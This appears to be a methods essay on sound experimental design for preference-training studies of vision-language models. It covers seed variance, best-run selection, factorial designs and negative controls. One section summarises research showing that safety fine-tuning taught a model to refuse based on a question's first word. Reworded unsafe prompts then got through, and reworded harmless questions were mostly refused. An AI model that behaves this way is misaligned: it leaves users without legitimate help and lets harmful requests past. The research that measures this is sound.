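Researchers sometimes run the same benchmark three times and use the spread of the scores as an error bar. This leaves out the error from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that scores from three evaluations of Qwen3-VL-8B with different random seeds had standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task tested. The model used greedy decoding, so its answers hardly changed between runs. The paper warns against treating that spread as the uncertainty in the score, because the choice of questions is a larger source of error.

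Retraining a model adds more variation, since a new seed can change the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Few alignment papers repeat their training runs, but work on related kinds of training gives some idea of the spread. *VLA-Retain* (2026) reports results over three seeds for robot-control models tuned to handle new camera views. On conditions other than the camera view, the tuned X-VLA model lost 4.0, 5.0 and 7.1 points, while OpenVLA-OFT gained 1.9, 3.8 and 1.2 points. A single run would have shown the right direction for each model, but the size of the change could have been wrong by a factor of two or three.

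Scores can vary much more between seeds when there are few training examples. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts VLMs to object detection, the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28 per cent of the mean score. On one dataset, identical training gave scores of 11.6, 6.8 and 15.0. The paper advises readers to treat differences below about one point as ties, but on that dataset even a difference of several points could be due to chance.

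Preference training on thousands of pairs is probably more stable, but its results still vary enough between runs to matter. Nam and Jeong's standard deviation of 1.5 points on AMBER implies a margin of error of about 4.2 points on the difference between two single runs. If both models hallucinate in around 20 per cent of descriptions, the independent error from the choice of images raises that margin to about 5.5 points. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each of their four trained models only once, and the 1.8-point spread among them is well within this margin.

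A model's scores can vary within one paper even when the model has had no further training. The July 2024 version of Amirloo and colleagues' study reports two LLaVA-Bench scores for LLaVA 1.6-7B, 80.85 and 78.96. The lower score appears only in the table on online and mixed DPO, where the model's MMHal-Bench score also changes, from 2.95 to 3.06, while its MM-Vet score stays at 43.94. The paper also reports two LLaVA-Bench scores for its DPO run on the full POVID dataset, 78.63 and 78.05. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions and uses GPT-4 as the judge, so a second evaluation could easily produce differences like these.

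The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Online DPO on POVID's prompts scores 82.61, which is 1.8 points above the higher baseline and 3.7 above the lower one. Ordinary DPO on POVID loses between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on which two scores a reader compares. A loss of 0.3 points suggests that DPO did no harm to general quality, while a loss of 2.8 suggests noticeable harm.

Results differ even more between research teams. For LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training, four teams report AMBER hallucination rates of 34.7, 35.9, 36.8 and 40.4 per cent. AMBER's images are the same for everyone, so the spread of almost six points probably comes from differences in prompts, decoding settings, length limits and software.

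### Unequal tuning and the best of many runs

For each offline method, Amirloo and colleagues reported the best result from a wide search over settings. For DPO they list four learning rates for the model, three for the connector, three numbers of epochs, three batch sizes and four values of $\beta$, which makes

$$
4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 432
$$

possible combinations. IPO and SLiC had three values of $\beta$ each, for 324 combinations. The researchers may not have run every combination. For PPO and RLOO, the paper lists a single learning rate and batch size each. The researchers chose RLOO's $\beta$ to balance the reward against the KL penalty.

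In the paper's comparison, PPO and RLOO did not reliably beat DPO, but a search as wide as DPO's might have found better settings for them. More test questions won't correct this, because an undertuned method really is worse at the settings used. That difference comes from the amount of tuning and is little evidence about the algorithms themselves.

Selection creates a second problem, which would remain even if every setting were equally good. Suppose each of $k$ runs has the same true score $\mu$, and its measured score varies around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $s$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected score of the best run is

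$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Y_1, \dots, Y_k)\big] = \mu + s\,e_k
$$

where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With $s = 1.5$ points, a researcher who reports the best run would show these gains from luck alone:

| Runs tried | $e_k$ | False gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| 432 | 2.99 | 4.5 |

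A method that gets 100 tries will therefore appear almost four points better than an identical one that gets a single try. The untrained baseline also gets only one try. In real searches the false gain is usually smaller, because runs that share a base model and test questions also share some of their errors. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.75, the false gain is half as large. Choosing the best checkpoint from a training run has the same effect as choosing among settings.

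Researchers can remove this false gain by choosing the settings on one set of questions, called a validation set, and reporting the chosen model's score on another. The winner's luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to new ones, so its expected test score in the example is $\mu$. Existing benchmarks are often too small to split. Splitting MMHal-Bench in half would leave 48 test questions and a margin of about 20 points. A better validation set would use similar questions about images from outside the benchmark.

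A validation set doesn't correct unequal tuning. If researchers try 432 settings for one method and only one for another, they may find settings for the first that really are better, and its advantage will then appear on new questions too. A fair comparison needs separate validation questions and a similar tuning effort for every method.

Reporting many measures gives researchers another chance to select a favourable result. If a method has no effect and a paper tests ten independent measures at the usual 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. Hallucination measures are usually correlated, which changes the figure, but a gain on one of many measures is still weak evidence unless the researchers named that measure in advance.

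### Safety gains that depend on wording

Safety training can produce a gain that is too large to be chance but still misleading. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on VLGuard, a dataset that teaches VLMs to refuse unsafe questions about images and answer harmless ones. The first word of a VLGuard question often indicates whether the model should refuse. More than 80 per cent of the harmless questions start with the same word, and another word starts only unsafe ones. A model can therefore learn to refuse certain wordings without learning much about harm, and test questions from the same dataset won't reveal this.

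Chen and colleagues rewrote the test questions so that unsafe ones began with a word typical of harmless questions, and vice versa. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. When a question is reworded three ways, it counts as a failure if any of the three answers is unsafe. RMU, an unlearning method, disrupts the model's internal representation of unsafe questions instead of teaching it to refuse.

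| Training | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, one rewording | Unsafe answers, three rewordings | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SFT on VLGuard | 0.2 | 24.7 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

With the original wording, SFT seems to eliminate almost all unsafe answers. With three rewordings of each question, the SFT model's rate of unsafe answers rises from 0.2 to 55.0 per cent. That rise overstates how much of the improvement is lost, because three attempts give every model more chances to fail, including the untrained one. Compared with the untrained model under the same test, SFT lowers the rate by 64 points with the original wording, 50 with one rewording and 35 with three. Most of the gain therefore remains after a single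 rewording.

The refusals of harmless questions are stronger evidence that the model learned a superficial cue. Rewording these questions does not change how often the untrained model refuses them, but it raises the SFT model's refusal rate from 4.5 to 91.8 per cent. The particular opening word is itself a cause, because Chen and colleagues found that rewording unsafe questions without it had little effect and that hiding it made the model more likely to refuse.

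A test on questions from another source would have raised doubts without any rewording. On SPA-VL, another safety dataset, SFT on VLGuard lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 46.4 to 14.3 per cent but raised refusals of harmless questions from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent. Much of the apparent safety came from refusing more questions of every kind. A VLM can similarly reduce hallucination by mentioning fewer objects.

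RMU's results need a similar check. RMU keeps unsafe answers rare when questions are reworded and refuses few harmless questions, a real advantage over SFT in this study. But 94 per cent of its replies to the original unsafe questions were irrelevant, and only 5 per cent were refusals. The safety score counts both kinds of reply as successes, even though an irrelevant reply, unlike a refusal, gives the user no explanation.

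## Study designs that separate the factors

Suppose researchers want to know how much the base model, the preference data and the algorithm each contribute to a fall in hallucination. They choose three base models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B) and three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC). Each base model also generates one preference dataset by answering the same prompts several times, and one judge picks a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. Training every combination of base model, dataset and algorithm with three random seeds takes $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 81$ runs. Designs that skip some or all of these runs rely on an assumption instead.

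| Design | Combinations trained | Runs with three seeds | What it estimates | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression over published results | 0 | 0 | Average differences between methods, adjusted for the base model | No interactions, and comparable tests and tuning across papers |
| One factor at a time | 7 | 21 | The effect of each change from one starting combination | The effect is the same from other starting points |
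| Latin square | 9 | 27 | Main effects | No interactions |
| Fully crossed | 27 | 81 | Main effects and interactions | Every combination is possible and meaningful |

### Regression over published results

The cheapest design fits an equation to scores that other teams have already reported. For system $i$, with base model $b$, data $d$ and algorithm $a$, the equation is

$$
Y_i = \alpha_{b(i)} + \delta_{d(i)} + \gamma_{a(i)} + e_i
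$$

Each base model has its own term $\alpha$, so the regression compares datasets ($\delta$) and algorithms ($\gamma$) only between systems that share a base model. The error $e_i$ is what the other terms don't explain.

The regression can't separate a dataset from an algorithm if the two always appear together. Adding three points to $\delta$ and taking three from $\gamma$ would fit the scores equally well. Most alignment papers introduce a dataset and a loss together, so a researcher usually has to use one term for the two combined.

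Nam and Jeong list AMBER hallucination rates for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which can be used to try to separate the factors. SENTINEL uses object detectors to check the model's sampled answers.

| Training | 7B (%) | 13B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.1 | 8.7 |
| HALVA | 33.3 | 28.8 | 4.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 46.4 | 34.1 | 12.3 |
| OPA-DPO | 13.7 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| SENTINEL | 13.6 | 11.9 | 1.7 |
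| ViPSy | 9.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |

The regression assumes no interactions, so it estimates that the larger base model lowers the rate by the same amount for every method. That estimate is 5.3 points, the average of the last column. The actual differences range from 0.4 to 12.3 points, so the assumption fits badly.

This matters when the regression is used to estimate a missing rate. The same comparison gives HSA-DPO's rate only on the 13B model (12.2 per cent) and RLAIF-V's only on the 7B model (15.8 per cent). Adding 5.3 points gives HSA-DPO a predicted rate of 17.5 per cent on the 7B model, which is worse than RLAIF-V's. If the regression uses logarithms, so that the base model changes the rate by a fixed proportion, the prediction is 15.1 per cent, which is better than RLAIF-V's. The comparison can't show which prediction is right because neither method has a score on both models.

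Wrong base-model labels further distort the regression's estimates. LLaVA-RLHF, for example, did not start from LLaVA-1.5, and leaving it out cuts the estimated effect of the base model from 5.3 points to 3.9. The estimates also reflect every difference in how the original papers tested and tuned their models. The regression is therefore weak evidence about causes, though it is useful for deciding which comparisons deserve new training runs.

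### Changing one factor at a time

A team with a modest budget can start from one combination, change a single factor, and return to the start before changing the next. Three settings per factor require the starting combination and six alternatives. For an algorithm $a_1$, the design estimates

$$
Y(b_0, d_0, a_1) - Y(b_0, d_0, a_0)
$$

This is a sound estimate of the algorithm's effect with base model $b_0$ and data $d_0$. Applying it to any other combination assumes that the factors don't interact. In the invented eight-cell example, the gains from making the three changes separately added up to only 10 of the 12 points. Amirloo and colleagues mostly used this design with LLaVA 1.6-7B, so their results describe that model best.

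Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had applied the same approach to text models. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released SFT model built on Llama 2, and measured the average score across six benchmark categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Factor changed | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
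| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on each of five datasets | PPO higher by 0.7 on average |
| Reward model | 13B and 70B, both trained on UltraFeedback | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | UltraFeedback prompts, and a mixture with more mathematics and code | 62.8 and 62.4 |

They concluded that preference data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The 14 datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, so the first row includes the effect of dataset size. The comparison of algorithms controls for size better, because both algorithms used the same labelled pairs and the larger datasets were cut to 60,908. Across the five datasets in that comparison, the choice of data changed the average score by 6.3 points under either algorithm, while PPO's advantage was 0.1 to 1.2 points.

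The average advantage is small, but the difference between PPO and DPO depends heavily on the dataset. On truthfulness, PPO scored 8.0 points below DPO with a dataset called Nectar, but 2.2 points above it with UltraFeedback.

Ivison and colleagues also tried their final recipe on a model built on Llama 3 8B. The mixed prompts lowered its average from 65.8 to 58.9, after lowering the Llama 2 model's by only 0.4 points. They describe the trends on the two base models as similar, and the direction is the same. But anyone who ignored the choice of prompts because it mattered least on Llama 2 could have lost almost seven points on Llama 3.

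### Nine combinations out of 27

With three algorithms, three base models and three datasets, a Latin square trains nine combinations, so that each algorithm is paired once with every base model and once with every dataset. This takes two more runs than changing one factor at a time from a baseline, but it averages each algorithm over three runs, while the one-factor design runs each alternative algorithm only once.

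The saving depends on there being no interactions. Suppose that the three algorithms are in fact identical and that every run scores 60, where higher is better, except that a model gains 6 points when it trains on its own answers. One possible Latin square would give these results:

| Base model | LLaVA's answers | Qwen's answers | InternVL's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | DPO, 66 | IPO, 60 | SLiC, 60 |
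| Qwen | SLiC, 60 | DPO, 66 | IPO, 60 |
| InternVL | IPO, 60 | SLiC, 60 | DPO, 66 |

DPO averages 66, while IPO and SLiC average 60. Every base model and every dataset averages 62, so nothing else in the results looks unusual. The researchers would conclude that DPO is 6 points better, when it scored higher only because every DPO run happened to use the model's own answers.

In general, let $A_a$ be the true main effect of algorithm $a$, measured from the overall average, and let $(BD)_{bd}$ be the interaction between base model $b$ and dataset $d$. If there are no three-way interactions, the Latin square estimates

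$$
\bar{Y}_a - \bar{Y} = A_a + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{(b,d)\,\in\, C_a} (BD)_{bd}
$$

where $C_a$ is the set of three cells that use the algorithm. In the example, $A_a$ is zero for DPO and the interaction is $+4$ in each of its cells, so its estimated effect is $+4$. For IPO and SLiC the estimate is $-2$. More seeds would not help, because they would measure the same misleading average more precisely.

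The eight-cell example has the same problem. The base model's main effect is 6 points, but training only the four combinations with one or three new settings gives an estimate of 7, and training only the other four gives 5.

Researchers can guard against an interaction they expect. Here they could rearrange the square so that each algorithm gets a model's own answers exactly once, and all three would then average 62. An unexpected interaction could still be confounded with an algorithm's effect, and such interactions seem to be common. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compared ways of removing bad preference pairs for text models, using DPO and seven other algorithms on Llama3-8B. Some algorithms worked particularly well with one cleaning method, an interaction the paper describes as "non-trivial".

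### Training every combination

The fully crossed design can estimate every term in

$$
Y_{bda} = \mu + B_b + D_d + A_a + (BD)_{bd} + (BA)_{ba} + (DA)_{da} + (BDA)_{bda} + e
$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, the single letters are main effects, the terms in brackets are interactions, and $e$ is the variation between seeds. A researcher can check whether the best algorithm changes with the data instead of assuming that it doesn't.

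The crossed design is also more precise, because every run helps estimate every main effect. If scores vary between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in Nam and Jeong's AMBER results, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two algorithms is 2.4 points when changing one factor at a time, 1.4 with the Latin square and 0.8 with all 81 runs. These margins exclude error from the choice of test questions, which more training runs do not reduce.

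A team limited to 27 runs could train each of the 27 combinations once. The margin would still be 1.4 points, because each algorithm would still have nine runs, and interactions between two factors would no longer distort the main effects. The team would have to estimate the variation between seeds by repeating one or two combinations, or by assuming that three-way interactions are negligible. This crossed design is usually better than a Latin square with three seeds. The main exception is when every combination needs its own tuning, because ten trials each would add 270 runs to the crossed design but only 90 to the Latin square.

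The factors cannot be fully crossed when some combinations make no sense, such as dense DPO with data that don't mark corrections. A main effect is an average over the settings chosen, so replacing LLaVA-1.5 with a newer model could change the algorithm's effect. The same answers may also be close to one base model's usual output and far from another's, so this plan includes a dataset from each model.

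The factors must also vary independently, which is harder than it sounds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* is a controlled study from 2025 that ran DPO on one text model, a Llama 3.1 8B model with only supervised fine-tuning. Its main results average three seeds. One experiment crossed the quality of the chosen answers with the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers, using a reward model to measure both. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, with an adjustment for answer length:

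| Gap between answers | Higher-quality chosen answers | Lower-quality chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 33.0 | 24.3 |
| Small | 28.4 | 21.3 |

The main effect is 7.9 points for quality and 3.8 for the gap. But within the "higher-quality" column, the chosen answers had an average reward of −2.98 with the large gap and −3.56 with the small one, so part of the apparent benefit of a wide gap came from the chosen answers being better. To check this, the researchers built two more datasets that kept the chosen answers identical and replaced only the rejected ones. The benefit of a wider gap fell to 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

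Even this correction cannot separate all three quantities, because the gap is the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's. Changing the gap while keeping the chosen answers fixed means changing the rejected answers, and the comparison that raised the quality of the chosen answers at a constant gap must also have raised that of the rejected ones. The study's separate experiment on UltraFeedback provides better evidence that the chosen answers are important. Improving the chosen answers while always using the worst rejected answers raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5, whereas changing the rejected answers while always using the best chosen ones moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5.

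### What to hold fixed, and when settings should differ

None of these designs works if something else changes along with the factor of interest. The 81-run plan would need at least these controls:

| Hold fixed | In practice |
|---|---|
| Pairs | Use the same number of pairs from the same prompts. If a filter shrinks one dataset, cut the others at random to match. |
| Updates | Give every run the same number of training steps and the same batch size. |
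| Tuning trials | Let every algorithm try the same number of settings, and choose between them on separate validation questions. |
| Decoding | Use the same test prompt, sampling method and length limit. |
| Judge | Use one version of one judge model, with one prompt, for every system. |

The table omits the learning rate because identical settings can be unfair. Ivison and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately in pilot experiments, settling on a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and three epochs for DPO, and $10^{-6}$ and one epoch for PPO. Training PPO for longer did not help and sometimes made it collapse, so training both for three epochs would have given DPO a false advantage. Using the same $\beta$ for both would not be neutral either, because the same value can impose a different constraint in each loss.

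When no single learning rate suits every algorithm, researchers should tune each algorithm equally instead. For example, they could test each one with every combination of five learning rates and two values of $\beta$, then retrain it at its best setting with new seeds. They would then be estimating how well each algorithm performs after ten tuning trials, rather than the effect of the loss at one fixed setting. Reporting the score at every learning rate would show whether the ranking of algorithms depends on the learning rate.

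The choice between shared and separate settings also arose in an older study, *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), by Bugliarello and colleagues. It examined five models that extended BERT, an early language model, to images: ViLBERT, LXMERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. Their developers had trained them on different data and disagreed about whether a model should process text and images in one stream or two. Bugliarello and colleagues retrained all five on the same 2.77 million image-caption pairs, with the same training objectives and hyperparameters. To measure how much results varied by chance, they pretrained each model ten times and, in a separate test, fine-tuned each one ten times.

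The claimed gaps between models narrowed, and most performed similarly. On VQAv2, a test of answering questions about images, the five models scored between 67.1 and 68.8. Across repeated fine-tuning runs, the average standard deviation was only 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them, found a significant difference between one-stream and two-stream models on only one of five measures.

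The shared settings did not suit LXMERT. Its developers had trained it for 20 epochs, but the controlled setup allowed only 10. It did worse on two tests than with its original hyperparameters, and its results varied the most between runs. Bugliarello and colleagues then left it out of the comparison of one-stream and two-stream models. That was reasonable, but it left ViLBERT as the only two-stream model, so the comparison could not separate the effect of having two streams from the effects of ViLBERT's other features.

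The matched setup isolated the effect of the embedding layer, which earlier papers had given little attention. This layer prepares the text and image features for the rest of the model, and it was the only remaining difference between VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. VisualBERT's layer omits the position of each image region, and the model did considerably worse than UNITER at finding the object that a phrase describes.

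### Dividing a gain with Shapley values

In the eight-cell example, averaging each factor's contribution over the six possible orders of changes gives these Shapley values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Base model:} \quad & (6+6+7+5+6+5)/6 = 5.83 \\
\text{Data:} \quad & (4+5+3+3+5+6)/6 = 4.33 \\
\text{Algorithm:} \quad & (2+1+2+4+1+1)/6 = 1.83
\end{aligned}
$$

The unrounded Shapley values add up to exactly 12. The main effects were 6, 4.5 and 2, which add up to 12.5. The extra half point comes from the three-way interaction, and the Shapley calculation subtracts a third of it from each main effect.

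Giving every order equal weight is a convention about fairness that doesn't follow from the models. A team that built its dataset years before its algorithm could reasonably prefer the historical order. Shapley values also describe only the change from one old system to one new one, so they don't predict what the next change will achieve. The new algorithm adds 4 points to the old base model with the new data, and 1 point to the new base model with the old data. Its Shapley value of 1.83 matches neither gain and gives no information about base models outside the example.

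### Negative controls and supervised baselines

Researchers can also use a negative control to test which part of a dataset or training signal produced a gain. They remove the supposed cause and repeat the training. The difference between the normal run and the control estimates how much of the gain depended on that cause, provided the control removes nothing else that matters.

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a control on physics problems similar to the gray-canvas experiments, which removed the content of the training images. They masked every training image so that the problems could not be solved from what was visible, and accuracy on normal test questions still rose. Further runs that deleted text or varied the share of masked images suggested that the model was learning from the remaining wording and from regularities in the dataset. Xiang and colleagues conclude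 that such a gain can't be credited entirely to better use of images. Images may still contribute when they are present.

If training without images recovers half of a gain, that does not prove that half of the normal run's gain had nothing to do with images. If a model can learn the same skill from either the text or the diagram, training without images and training without text could each recover the whole gain, so the two shares would add up to 200 per cent.

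Controls are more informative when the tests are more specific. SeePhys Pro has four versions of each problem, which move the same information step by step from the text into the image. Training with masked images raised accuracy but did not reliably close the gap between the text and image versions. In Ye and colleagues' Geometry3K runs with a 3B model, reading the value of a marked item improved by 14.3 points after training on real images and by 13.8 after training on gray canvases. Finding a named point in a plot improved by only 1.8 points even with real images, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.0. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 5 points of zero as no meaningful change. Setting such a limit beforehand lets researchers distinguish evidence of little or no effect from a failure to detect one.

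Preference training allows a further control, in which researchers swap the chosen and rejected labels at random in half of the pairs. For a gap $u$, the average DPO loss is then

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-u}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{u})
$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$. The labels now give the model no reason to prefer either answer. If the benchmark score still rises, the judge's choices did not cause that part of the gain.

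Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers tests something else, namely whether the model needed the rejected answers at all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a theoretical reason to expect that it sometimes doesn't. When the chosen answers stay fixed, the model writes new rejected answers as it trains, and $\beta$ is small, the DPO update is approximately an SFT update with a penalty for moving away from the reference. The paper's AlpacaEval 2 scores fit this prediction:

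| Training | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| DPO with newly written rejected answers | 19.0 | 37.6 |

SFT alone achieved 95 per cent of DPO's gain on the first dataset and 93 per cent on the second. Researchers who compared DPO only with the untrained model could have credited the preference signal with a gain that came mostly from imitating good answers. This result does not hold for all data. SFT on VaPR's chosen answers made all six VLMs worse, although DPO on the same pairs improved them. The SFT baseline also needs its own tuning, since a learning rate that suits DPO may be far too low for SFT.

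### When method and data form a package

Developers can object that they designed the method and the data to work together, so the right comparison is between complete packages. Dense DPO needs marked corrections, and NaPO is designed to handle the unreliable pairs in its own dataset. Testing either on someone else's data could make a good idea look useless, much as training for ten epochs made LXMERT look weak.

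Comparing systems as whole packages is correct for someone choosing which one to use. If the question is which training procedure is better, the packages need the same base model, since the base model is rarely part of the invention. They also need the same test and a similar amount of tuning.

The claim that the new data and the new loss belong together can also be tested. If it is true, combining them should produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Checking this requires training the same base model with all four combinations of old or new data and old or new loss. Zhang, Tang and colleagues' results for NaPO come close to such a test. On their measure of language bias, most of the gain appeared only when the new loss and data were combined, which supports using them together. On Object HalBench, however, the new loss alone achieved most of the gain, so a team concerned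 only with hallucination could use it without the new data.

Testing the parts of a package separately can also show that its most distinctive component has little effect. Nam and Jeong used plain DPO so that any gain would come from how ViPSy builds its preference pairs. They then tested versions without the visual cue and with a cue built from cropped images instead of generated ones. Each score below is the average of five hallucination measures from AMBER and Object HalBench, and lower is better.

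| How LLaVA-1.5-7B's training pairs were built | Average |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24 |
| Own answers, no cue | 7.14 |
| Own answers, cue from cropped images | 4.76 |
| Own answers, cue from generated images | 3.72 |

Most of the reduction again occurs without any cue, and using generated images instead of simple crops accounts for only 5 per cent of it. The full combination is still the best of the four, but a team without an image generator could get most of the benefit from the other parts.

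Other researchers will reuse a paper's dataset or loss separately, as they have done with RLAIF-V's data. A paper that introduces both should therefore report results for plain DPO and for the new loss, each on both the new dataset and an existing one. If the new loss cannot run on any existing dataset, the paper can still report plain DPO on the new data, and it should credit the loss only with the improvement over that score.
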